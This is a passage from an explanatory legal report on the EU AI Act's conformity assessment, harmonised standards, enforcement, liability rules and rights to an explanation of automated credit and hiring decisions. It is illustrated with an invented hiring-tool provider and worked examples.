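Before a high-risk system goes on sale, a conformity assessment must establish that it meets the Act's requirements for data, documentation, logs, oversight and accuracy. For a hiring tool such as Tamsel's, the provider does this assessment alone.

### Self-assessment and its exceptions

Article 43 prescribes "internal control" for seven of the eight areas in Annex III, including employment, credit and public benefits, so no outsider has to read Tamsel's technical documentation before recruiters start using its tool. Tamsel itself checks that its quality management system meets Article 17 and compares the documentation with the legal requirements. It also confirms that its design process and its monitoring after sale match the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark, and registers the tool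 in the EU database.

The eighth area is biometrics. A provider of face recognition for the police may assess its own system only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or, where they exist, the Commission's own common specifications. Otherwise a notified body, an independent certifier that a member state has approved, must assess the system.

AI in products covered by Annex I goes through the procedure set by the product's own law, so a notified body that certifies a diagnostic device will also check the AI requirements. Some product laws let manufacturers skip the notified body if they follow standards. Under the 2026 amendments, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces in full, manufacturers keep that option only if they have also applied standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements.

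Söderlund (2025), in *High-risk AI transparency?*, a legal study from Lund University, doubts that this division matches the risk. She asks whether systems used in social benefits or law enforcement might be just as dangerous as medical software, which needs an outside check. The Commission originally justified self-assessment as a way to limit the burden on companies and on certifiers, who need time to build capacity. The Commission can later extend outside checks to more of Annex III without a new law.

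An outside check has limits. A certifier tests a system on particular data at a particular time, and Tamsel's supplier could update the language model a week later. Certifiers are allowed to examine a trained model and its parameters but not the source code, which the Commission's first draft of the Act would have let them see. But a certifier would notice if Tamsel had never tested for bias. Under internal control, a careless provider can overlook the omission and still sign the declaration in good faith.

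Both routes depend on verifiable evidence. Buscemi and colleagues observe that companies often struggle to turn the Act's abstract duties into concrete checks, which technical standards are supposed to do for them.

### Harmonised standards and what they are worth

Under Article 40, authorities must presume that a system meets a requirement if it conforms to a harmonised standard covering that requirement. The Commission requests these standards from CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies and electrotechnical committees. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, writes a draft and puts it out for public consultation, and the national members vote on the result. The Commission then checks the standard against the law, and the presumption applies only once the Commission has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Tamsel may prove compliance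 in some other way, but this will seldom be cheaper for a company of thirty people.

The Commission made its first request for standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and then an extended one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's research service. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first standard to appear, EN 18286 on quality management, in July 2026. The Commission cited it on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

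The other standards were still drafts in October. The dates below come mainly from Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026), and those for human oversight come from the German standards body DIN.

| Subject | Standard | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Cited on 14 October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Consultation until 30 July 2026 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Consultation until 20 August 2026 |
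| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | In development |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | Consultation until 7 October 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Consultation until 30 July 2026 |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | With the Commission in July 2026; consultation planned for September |
| Data quality and governance | prEN 18284 | With the Commission in July 2026; consultation planned for September |

So far, Tamsel can obtain a presumption that it is properly organised, but not that its tool is accurate or its data are sound. CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* reports that several standards may not arrive until April 2027. The Commission took about three months to cite EN 18286 after its adoption. If it takes as long to cite the others, providers will have less than five months to apply them before the Annex III duties begin on 2 December 2027. CADE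 adds that the Commission is drafting fallback guidelines. These may help, but following them would not give providers a presumption of conformity.

### The drafts on logging, transparency and human oversight

A project page of the Institute for Standardization of Serbia shows that one draft originally covered all three subjects. JTC 21 has since split it into three parts. The part on logging reached public consultation in May 2026, more than a year after the date by which the Commission wanted the standard finished.

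Article 12 leaves Tamsel to decide what its logs should contain. The logging draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), would narrow that choice by giving providers a method for selecting events. It sorts events by their purpose: analysing hazardous situations, spotting changes that may amount to a substantial modification, monitoring the system after sale, and helping the deployer watch over it. A hiring tool might record each change of model version to help spot substantial modifications, and the monthly share of women on the shortlist to help monitor the system after sale. The provider would have to keep reassessing its list of events, protect the logs, and describe the logging in the technical documentation and the instructions for use.

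The draft refers to ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on the same subject. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that this standard reached its final draft in the spring but is not finished either.

The human oversight part, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), distinguishes between reviewing outputs afterwards, intervening when an alert sounds, and monitoring continuously. It sets requirements for letting a person disregard, override or reverse an output, and for cases where nobody could intervene in time. It also has a section on testing for automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. If that section is kept after the consultation, a provider could no longer prove effective oversight just by showing that the system has an override button, and would need some evidence of how people behave when the system is wrong.

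The transparency part will probably matter most for opaque models, because it could settle in practice how far Article 13 obliges providers to explain individual scores. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes a draft with transparency requirements and guidance for any sector. If good instructions and a list of error rates are enough to meet the final standard, most providers will read Article 13 that way, and an authority that disagrees will have to overcome the presumption of conformity.

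### Should private bodies decide this?

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, objects that a private committee, JTC 21, is writing rules that affect fundamental rights. According to *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*, the group counted 143 committee members, of whom 55% came from companies and consultancies, 16% from universities and 9% from civil society.

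The group complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, that the public could not see the committee's minutes or find out whose interests its members represent. It relied on two Court of Justice judgments, *James Elliott Construction* (2016), which held that harmonised standards form part of EU law, and *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), which found an overriding public interest in access to them. Yet people who want to comment on a draft may have to pay to own a copy, and DIN charges at least €105.20 for the draft on human oversight.

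In January 2025 the European Commission wrote to the group that it was not responsible for the content of standards or for how CEN and CENELEC produce them. But in its later reply to the Ombudsman, it accepted that it must monitor the work in detail and check the final text against the law. Seven of its officials follow the committee as non-voting observers, and about a dozen reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. Parliament and member states can formally object to a standard after its citation. The Commission still called standardisation a "private, independently operating activity" and said it could not interfere with technical content that satisfied the law. When the group asked for the affiliations of the committee's experts, the Commission said it had no documents showing them.

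The committee's defenders can also point to its breadth. Smith calls it one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory, and CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* says the consumer organisation ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the start.

The European Ombudsman found no maladministration by the Commission, concluding that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them and is working to involve civil society more. But in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, she asked for more openness from the organisations that write the standards.

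The objection is more serious for some standards than for others. It hardly matters for the file format of a log, where engineers know best. It matters more for bias, because the Act leaves open how large a gap between women and men is acceptable. Setting that limit is a political choice, which the committee will either make itself by putting a number in the bias standard or leave to providers such as Tamsel. The Commission can reject a standard that contradicts the Act, but its review offers much less protection on questions the Act leaves open.

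### What authorities may see

After the tool goes on sale, a national market surveillance authority can check it. Article 74(12) gives the authority full access to the documentation and to the data sets the provider used to train, validate and test the tool. The authority can also demand the logs. General EU product law also lets it enter business premises and inspect them without warning. If Tamsel has no technical documentation, the authority can set a deadline and then restrict the tool or take it off the market.

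An authority can get source code only under stricter conditions. Under Article 74(13), it must make a reasoned request, need the code to assess whether the system complies, and have either exhausted tests and audits based on the data and documentation or found them insufficient. Tamsel's code would probably reveal little about why the tool disadvantages women, because it contains the instructions to the language model and some ordinary software, while the behaviour comes from weights on the supplier's computers. An authority would learn more by running thousands of test CVs through the tool.

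Under Article 77, equality bodies and other bodies that protect fundamental rights obtain documents through this authority. If the documents do not settle whether someone's rights were infringed, they can ask the authority to organise a technical test. This helps, for example, an equality body that has received ten complaints about one hiring tool but has no engineers to examine it.

Article 78 requires everyone who receives such information to protect trade secrets, including source code. A rejected applicant may complain to the authority under Article 85, but the Act gives her no right to see the authority's findings.

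The law firm Orrick explains in *EU AI Act Update* (2026) that the amendments made the AI Office solely responsible for supervising most systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or group made both. If the maker of Tamsel's language model used it to build and sell a hiring tool, the AI Office would supervise that tool, while a national authority would supervise Tamsel's.

### The case for telling overseers everything and the public little

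Söderlund argues that these rules amount to "qualified transparency", a term from the American legal scholar Frank Pasquale. It means that an expert body sees everything, must keep it confidential, and uses it on the public's behalf. The idea is a response to trade secrecy, which AI companies rely on heavily because patents and copyright often fit their systems badly.

Söderlund argues that the EU's Trade Secrets Directive already allows laws that make companies disclose secrets to authorities in the public interest. The AI Act is such a law, so a provider cannot refuse an authority's request by claiming confidentiality. She also argues that disclosure achieves little unless the recipient understands the material, is independent and can impose sanctions. She finds that the Act meets these conditions because it requires expert staff and impartiality and provides for fines.

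The legal part is convincing, except for one step. Söderlund suggests that companies following harmonised standards could no longer claim secrecy for the information the standards cover, because it would be generally known. But a published standard shows only what every provider must do. Anyone may learn from it that Tamsel has to test for bias, but the test result stays in Tamsel's files.

The institutional part describes what the Act requires of member states, not what they have built. Söderlund warns that authorities decide when to intervene, that governments underfunded the bodies enforcing data protection law, and that more than 60% of EU companies trying to hire such specialists struggle to find them. Because most of Annex III relies on self-assessment, full disclosure usually happens only after an authority becomes suspicious. She wrote before the 2026 amendments, when rights bodies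 could still request documents directly from companies. Now a slow market surveillance authority can delay their inquiries too.

Outsiders also cannot judge whether the overseer did its job. Pasquale's example is the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which investigated whether Google favoured its own services in search results. It closed the case with a short statement, and the public never saw the detailed grounds. The European Commission, which like the FTC had access to inside information, pursued similar allegations and fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017.

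Publishing outcomes would ease this problem without exposing source code. The amendments go partway by requiring the AI Office to publish its decisions on non-compliant systems, including the company's name, the main content of the decision and any penalty. Qualified transparency is a sensible rule for code and training data, but a weak reason to withhold error rates from the people affected because, as Cofone and Strandburg argued, competitors gain almost nothing from knowing those rates.

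### Authorities and fines

By Rost's count, more than half of the member states missed the deadline of 2 August 2025 for designating their authorities. By March 2026 only eight had notified the Commission of their single point of contact, according to a European Parliament briefing that Gao (2026) cites in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. This notification is a formality, and the figure does not show how many countries have working supervision or how many authorities have the staff to read a provider's documentation. The high-risk duties do not start until December 2027, so the remaining countries still have time.

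Article 99 sets three ceilings for fines:

| Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Banned practices | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Most duties of providers and deployers, including those for high-risk systems | €15 million or 3% |
| Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information to authorities | €7.5 million or 1% |

The higher figure applies to large companies and the lower one to small and medium-sized ones. Suppose Tamsel has a turnover of €4 million and the supermarket chain €10 billion. Tamsel could be fined at most €120,000 for selling a tool that breaks the high-risk rules, while the chain could be fined up to €300 million for ignoring its duties as a deployer. Except for banned practices, the amendments extend the lower ceilings to "small mid-caps", which Orrick describes as companies with fewer than 750 employees and limited turnover or assets.

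The amendments also applied the €15 million or 3% ceiling on fines to breaches of Article 25(4), which requires written agreements with suppliers. This gives Tamsel a stronger argument when it asks the language model's maker for help, although a small customer may hesitate to report its most important supplier.

These figures are maximums, and member states set the detailed rules, including whether public authorities pay fines. None of the money goes to the person the system harmed, who needs a separate claim for compensation that the AI Act does not provide.

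### When a diagnostic device fails

The new Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) provides such a claim for some kinds of harm. Member states must adopt national rules to implement it by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market or put into service after that date. Older products stay under a 1985 directive, which did not make clear whether software was a product. The new directive explicitly covers software, including AI systems, and makes the manufacturer liable for a defect even if the manufacturer was not careless.

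Suppose that in 2027 a hospital buys software that searches lung scans for tumours. The software marks a patient's scan as clear. Eight months later a doctor finds a tumour and, looking back, can see it in the first scan. The patient sues the manufacturer. Normally she must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage.

A patient will struggle to prove that diagnostic software is defective. One missed tumour proves that the software made an error, but every diagnostic test misses some tumours. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, so the patient needs to know how the software performs in general, and the manufacturer has that information.

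Under Article 9, if she presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The two scans and the second doctor's opinion should be enough. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who reads the documents. It can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an understandable form, rather than as 40,000 pages of raw logs. If the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, the court must presume that the product is defective.

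Suppose the manufacturer complies, and its monitoring reports show that the software missed 80 of 400 confirmed tumours, when the advertised miss rate of 5% would mean 20. This is good evidence of a defect, but the patient still cannot prove that the defect affected her own scan. Her tumour could be one of the 20 that the software would have missed even if it had worked as advertised, and nobody can say why the network missed it.

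Under Article 10(4), the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but faces excessive difficulties in proving them, particularly because of technical complexity. The directive's recitals give the need to explain the inner workings of an AI system as an example of such difficulty, and they do not require her to prove that the difficulty exists. On these invented figures, 60 of the 80 misses exceed the advertised rate. If her tumour was typical of those the software missed, there is a 75% probability that the defect explains her case, and a court could well call that likely. She would also have to show that the delay made her illness worse, which is a question for doctors.

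The manufacturer can rebut the presumption, perhaps by showing that the hospital used a scanner the software did not support. It cannot reduce what it owes the patient by arguing that the hospital's doctor should have noticed the tumour too. It may escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time, unless national law excludes this defence. A neural network's opacity may not support this defence, because a manufacturer can discover that the network misses tumours by counting them, without understanding how it works.

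If the patient shows that the device violated a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm, the court must presume that the device was defective. According to the recitals, this presumption also covers products that lack the logging functions the law requires. The AI Act's own logging duty applies to devices like this one from August 2028, after which a manufacturer that saves money on logging may lose lawsuits as a result.

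### When a hiring tool rejects someone unfairly

An applicant whom Tamsel's tool wrongly scored at 64 gets none of this help. The Product Liability Directive compensates for death, personal injury, damage to property, and the loss of data that people do not use for professional purposes, such as private photos deleted by a faulty program. Personal injury includes medically recognised psychological harm, but a lost salary on its own is purely economic loss. Under the recitals, neither purely economic loss nor discrimination triggers liability by itself.

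In 2022 the Commission proposed a second law for cases like hers, the AI Liability Directive. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault caused the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and did so later that year. Under the directive, the applicant would still have had to prove fault, but a disclosure order could have brought Tamsel's test results into court.

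Her main remaining option is to sue the supermarket chain under equality law. If she establishes facts that suggest sex discrimination, the chain has to prove that there was none. If the chain loses, it pays her and can then try to recover the money from Tamsel under their contract.

The applicant has difficulty finding those first facts. In *Meister* (2012), a German company had twice rejected a software developer, and the Court of Justice held that EU equality law gave her no right to learn whether the company had hired someone else. But a court may count an employer's refusal to disclose any information as one factor against it. The ratio of 0.70 in Tamsel's instructions for use could serve as such a first fact if the applicant knew it existed.

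## Credit scores and the right to an explanation

People whom an automated system has turned down can also ask the company why. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, has given them this right since 2018. Article 22 generally bans decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may take such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Where Article 22 applies, Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

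Companies could interpret both articles narrowly. A company could argue that a human had formally made the decision, or send a vague paragraph about statistics and claim that it was meaningful information. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) addressed the first argument in 2023 and the second in 2025, both times in disputes over credit scores.

### SCHUFA: when a score is itself a decision

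SCHUFA is a private German company that tells banks, shops and phone companies how likely a person is to pay. It assigns the person to a group with similar characteristics and predicts that the person will behave as the group did. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the court papers as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms. It refused to disclose the elements of the calculation or their weights, citing trade secrecy, and added that its customers made the decisions.

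If that last argument were right, OQ might not be able to get an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would not owe her one under Article 15(1)(h), because only the lender would be making a decision, and the lender could not give her one because it doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint in 2020. OQ went to the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

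The CJEU answered in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), this was the first time it had interpreted Article 22. It checked three conditions:

- There must be a decision. The CJEU read this word broadly enough to include the result of a calculation.
- The decision must rest solely on automated processing. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring did.
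- The decision must affect the person legally or in a similarly significant way. The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

The CJEU concluded that producing a score is an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract. It reasoned that companies could otherwise get around Article 22 by splitting the work between a scorer and a lender.

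The ruling also affects whether credit scoring is lawful, because a score that counts as an automated decision is unlawful unless one of the three exceptions applies. The only provision in German law that might have provided an exception was section 31 of the Federal Data Protection Act. The Wiesbaden court doubted that this section was enough, because it regulates how companies use scores, not how agencies produce them. The CJEU left that question to the Wiesbaden court.

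The ruling's weak point is the phrase "draws strongly". A bank that also looks at salary and savings can say the score was only one factor, and a rejected customer cannot see the bank's internal procedure.

### Dun & Bradstreet: what the company must explain

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a woman, CK, a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected it from having to say more than it already had. Its explanation so far included the statement that it had given certain socio-demographic data about CK "equal weighting". The company lost in 2019, and the ruling became final. It then sent CK nothing further, but the City Council of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling,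 decided that the company had done enough.

CK challenged this before the Administrative Court in Vienna, which appointed an expert to work out what Dun & Bradstreet had to disclose to her. According to the expert, the company had to provide the personal data used in the score, the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. So that she could check this information, it also had to provide a list of scores produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The court had reason to want a check because the information CK had already received showed very good credit standing, but the refusal was based on an assessment that she could not pay €10 a month.

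The Vienna court asked how much an explanation must contain, whether the person must be able to verify it, and what happens if it would reveal trade secrets or other people's data. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result, even if the system is complex. The explanation must be concise, intelligible and easy to access, and show the person which of her data the company used.

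The words "actually applied" help CK most, because they mean Dun & Bradstreet has to explain the assessment that led to her being refused the contract, including why it differed from the favourable one it showed her.

The CJEU did not adopt the expert's list. It held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because an ordinary person would not understand it. A formula common in credit scoring shows why:

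$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n)}}$$

Here *p* is the probability that the person will pay, the *x* values are facts about her, and the *w* values are their weights. If *n*, the number of facts, is 250 and she receives the formula with all 250 weights, she has the complete method but will probably not find out that her recent move was what counted against her.

The explanation is meant to let people use their rights under Article 22(3) to have a human look at the case, give their own view, and contest the decision. The CJEU therefore suggested that a national court could accept an explanation as sufficient if the company tells the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

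### A worked example

Suppose a credit agency gives a loan applicant 565 points and the bank requires 600. The agency's system, invented here, adds up points for four facts:

| Fact | Applicant's record | Points | Alternative | Points | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time at current address | 1 year | 25 | 3 years | 70 | 610 |
| Loan enquiries in the past year | 4 | 60 | 1 | 90 | 595 |
| Age of oldest bank account | 6 years | 150 | 10 years | 165 | 580 |
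| Unpaid debts | None | 330 | Already the best result | 330 | 565 |

A suitable answer might read:

> You received 565 points, and the bank required 600. We used four facts: how long you have lived at your address, how often you asked for loans in the past year, the age of your oldest bank account, and whether you have unpaid debts. According to our records, you have lived at your address for one year. If you had lived there for three years, you would have received 45 more points, and your total of 610 would have been enough. Asking for fewer loans alone would not have changed the result.

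This is much more useful than "equal weighting". If the applicant has lived there since 2023 and the agency has the wrong date, she can have it corrected. If she moved to escape a violent partner, she can ask a person at the bank to take that into account. She can also object that frequent moves are weak evidence of whether someone repays loans.

An agency could still mislead her with a true answer. The Vienna expert's examples of data behind the score included date of birth, address and sex. If being a man would also have added 45 points, an agency would prefer to mention only the address. The answer therefore has to list all the data used, as well as one change that would have raised her score.

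She should also be careful not to treat the answer as a promise. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a loan applicant whose bank advises her to raise her account balance from $4,000 to $14,000. Saving that much takes her two years. By then she is older and earns more, and a complex model may react to those changes too. In a simple points table, the 45 points for the address stay the same whatever else changes, at least until the agency revises the table.

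### Trade secrets

A simple explanation is easier to understand than a formula but harder to check, as CK's case shows. To address this, the CJEU requires a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data to give that information to the data protection authority or the court. The authority or court then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see.

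In the worked example, the agency might argue that competitors would copy its table. A judge could read the whole table, confirm that three years at one address earn 45 more points, and let the applicant see her own four rows but not those for other people. The judge could also find that the table is not a trade secret. EU law protects information as a trade secret only if it is secret, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it that way.

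Austrian law, as a rule, denied access whenever it would endanger a business secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR rules out such a provision, because a state cannot decide in advance how to balance the right of access against the secret. But the court gave judges little guidance on how much a secret should count, except that the person must not end up with nothing, so two courts could reach different results on the same score. The procedure also takes time, and few people will go through it for a €10 phone contract.

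### How German courts apply the rulings

The legal scholar Janal (2026) writes in *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung* that German civil courts mostly carried on as before. She accuses them of finding new arguments for their old position, and points out that private credit agencies in France are not allowed to collect data on consumers at all.

Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, ruled on four SCHUFA cases on 21 October 2026. Each claimant had received a letter in 2023 with the scores that SCHUFA had sent to companies over the past year and a risk rating for each type of data, such as past defaults or length of credit history. They wanted to know how SCHUFA had arrived at these scores and ratings. The Higher Regional Court in Dresden had ruled at least partly in their favour.

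SCHUFA won all four appeals, and Dresden must hear the cases again. Rijo (2026) reports in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* that the written reasons are less favourable to the company. If a score really decided whether a bank or shop would deal with someone, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed the ratings against each other. It cannot refuse merely by calling the method a business secret. The judges also criticised six higher regional courts for demanding too much proof from consumers.

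The Dresden court must now examine whether each score was decisive. The Federal Court of Justice doubted that the right to an explanation covers the "base score", which SCHUFA calculated only for consumers themselves. That doubt follows from the CJEU's reasoning, since a bank can't draw strongly on a score it never receives. But if the base score is excluded, a person might have no right to an explanation of the only score she knows.

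In *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("transparency only once it hurts"), the lawyer Hubrig (2026) warns against dismissing the rulings as outdated just because SCHUFA is replacing its old method. The title fairly describes a right that applies only after a score has lost someone a contract. Anyone who wants to check their score before looking for a flat or a loan needs SCHUFA's cooperation.

### SCHUFA's new score

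SCHUFA launched a simpler credit score on 17 March 2026 (BIIA, *SCHUFA Group revenue grows again in 2025*, 2026). The old method used 250 criteria (IamExpat, *What are the new changes to Germany’s SCHUFA credit score system?*). The new one uses twelve and gives points for each. SCHUFA says that age, origin, sex and name do not count (Biallo, 2026). People can look up their result with an explanation tool, and they now see the same score that companies see. SCHUFA calls it the world's first completely transparent credit score.

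A company that uses a points table can give every applicant the kind of answer the CJEU suggested, without needing an explanation method. SCHUFA had defended the secrecy of its weights in court for years, so its decision to reveal a points system weakens the argument that credit scoring depends on secrecy.

Making the score transparent has not satisfied everyone. The German consumer federation vzbv (2026) collected complaints from people whose rating had dropped from "very good" or "excellent" to "good", "acceptable" or even "sufficient" although their finances had not changed. One found the drop neither transparent nor justified. A points table shows such a person which criterion lowered her score, but not why that criterion should matter or what score a particular bank requires.

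Many companies also still use the old scores. SCHUFA's *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score* reports that around 25% of companies have switched from its industry scores and that SCHUFA expects about half of all corporate customers to use the new score by the end of 2026. Banks can generally switch only after notifying their supervisor and obtaining its approval. Until a bank switches, it may reject a customer based on an old score even if she has studied her new one in detail.

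### Article 86, condition by condition

The AI Act has its own right to an explanation, in Article 86. It applies if several conditions are met:

- **The system.** The decision must be based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. Point 5(b) of the annex covers systems that evaluate creditworthiness, except those that detect financial fraud. Article 86 leaves out critical infrastructure, which is point 2 of the annex, and AI in products under Annex I. A patient whose scan a diagnostic device misread therefore cannot use it.
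- **The decision.** A deployer must have taken it. A human may have been involved, though Recital 171 speaks of decisions based "mainly" on the output.
- **The effect.** The decision must have legal effects or affect the person similarly significantly, in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Her own view counts here, although a court would presumably expect it to be plausible.
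- **Other law.** EU or national law may restrict the right, for example to protect police investigations. Under paragraph 3, Article 86 applies only to the extent that EU law does not already provide the same right elsewhere.

The person can then demand from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. A bank might answer that the score counted for about half of its assessment, that an employee also considered the applicant's income and rent, and that it refused the loan because of the low score and the high rent. It is less clear whether the bank must also explain why the score was low. The applicant could argue that a "meaningful" explanation must include this if the score was the main reason for the refusal. The bank could reply that Article 86 mentions the system's role but not its logic.

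The bank may not know the reasons behind a credit score. In the SCHUFA case, the CJEU solved this problem by treating the agency's score as a decision, but Article 86 brings it back by making the deployer responsible. If a credit agency runs the AI system on its own computers and sends the bank only a number, even the deployer's identity is open to dispute, because the agency uses the system but the bank decides about the loan. A court could apply the SCHUFA reasoning and treat the agency as a deployer that takes a decision, but no ruling has settled this.

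The two laws compare as follows:

| | GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Solely automated, including a score on which a third party draws strongly | Based on the output of an Annex III system, even if a human decides |
| Effect | Legal or similarly significant | The same, plus harm to health, safety or fundamental rights in the person's own view |
| Who must answer | The company that controls the data processing, such as a credit agency | The deployer, such as a bank |
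| Content | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Related rights | Human intervention, giving one's view, contesting the decision | None in the article itself |
| Deadline for the answer | One month, which the company can extend by two | None stated |
| Maximum fine | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover | Left to national law, because Article 99 does not list Article 86 among the duties with a fixed ceiling |

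### When people can start to use Article 86

The safe date for relying on Article 86 is 2 December 2027, although its wording could support an earlier one. The 2026 amendments postponed the parts of Chapter III that classify high-risk systems and set out the duties for them. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, for which the Act's general start date was 2 August 2026. A claimant could therefore argue that the right already exists, since Annex III already lists credit scoring. But Article 6(2), which makes the listed systems high-risk, is in the postponed part. Until it applies, there is strictly no high-risk system to which Article 86 can refer, and a court would probably dismiss the claim.

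Even after December 2027, the right may not cover the system that scored a person. The exemption for older systems in Article 111(2) covers their "operators", a term that includes deployers, so a private bank that uses an exempt system probably owes no explanation under Article 86. This exemption could apply to SCHUFA's new score. The software behind the score may not even be an AI system, if statisticians fixed the points and the software only adds them up. The GDPR has neither limit, because it covers any automated processing of personal data, however old or simple.

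### Whether Article 86 adds anything

Scholars disputed for years whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued in 2017 that it did not, because the word "explanation" appears only in Recital 71, which is not binding. They read Article 15 as a right to general information about how a system works. Selbst and Powles replied the same year that information about the logic of a decision is meaningful only if it helps the person understand and contest that decision, and that such information is effectively an explanation.

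In the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, the CJEU found that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and the result. Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025), in *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*, still call this right implicit and describe Article 86 of the AI Act as a significant step because it guarantees explanations explicitly, but this contrast no longer holds after the judgment.

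Paragraph 3 of Article 86 strengthens the sceptics' case, because it leaves the AI Act only what other EU law, such as the GDPR, does not already cover. The Consumer Credit Directive of 2023, which national laws had to apply from 20 November 2026, covers part of what the GDPR does not. It lets a consumer ask the lender for a clear explanation and a human review whenever the credit check involves automated processing of personal data. This right covers most consumer loans and does not require the processing to be the sole basis of the decision, so Article 86 will add little for credit.

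Article 86 adds more for decisions in which a human plays a real part and no special law applies. At the supermarket chain that uses Tamsel's hiring tool, for example, nobody opens the file of an applicant who scores 64. The score effectively rejects her, so under the SCHUFA judgment she has a good claim to an explanation through the GDPR today. Another applicant scores 72, and a recruiter reads his CV and turns him down, partly because of the score. If the recruiter really thought about the decision, the GDPR gives him no right to an explanation. Article 86 may give him one from December 2027, provided that the score was important enough.

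Article 86 adds only modestly to the GDPR, but it removes an odd incentive. Under the GDPR alone, a company can avoid explaining a decision by adding a human to the process. Once Article 86 applies, adding a human will still change which law the applicant has to cite and how much the company must explain, but it will no longer remove the duty to explain.

### Pending cases and a proposed change to the GDPR

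The first case to raise Article 86 before the CJEU is a poor test of it, because the case concerns telecoms billing, which is not listed in Annex III, and a program that multiplies minutes by a price does not infer anything. A Bulgarian telecoms company sued a customer over unpaid bills, and he replied that its automatic calculation of the fees was subject to Article 86 (Inside Global Tech, *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making*, 2025). The court in Sofia referred 17 questions to the CJEU, including whether customers may learn which algorithm and parameters produced an invoice and whether a judge may demand the source code (Official Journal of the European Union, *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA*, 2025).

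In December 2025, the CJEU rejected a second set of questions from the same dispute as manifestly inadmissible because the Sofia court had not supplied enough information, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II* (2026). The first case was still open in May 2026, as was another, C-245/25. EU Law Radar reports that in C-245/25 a national court asks whether a company satisfies Article 86 if an expert has checked the AI's result. If so, a company could tell people that a decision had been checked without explaining the reasons for it. But Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, argues that neither case can succeed on the basis of Article 86, "at least not yet".

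A case on the GDPR may matter sooner. An Austrian consumer association sued the online shop Universal Versand for automatically refusing to let some customers pay later or in instalments because of their credit rating. MLex's *EU judges to weigh if online payment refusals on credit scores breach* (2025) reports that the CJEU must decide whether this is an automated decision under the GDPR. The customers could still buy by paying at once, so the shop can argue that the refusal did not affect them significantly. If the CJEU agrees, companies will not have to explain many everyday uses of credit scores.

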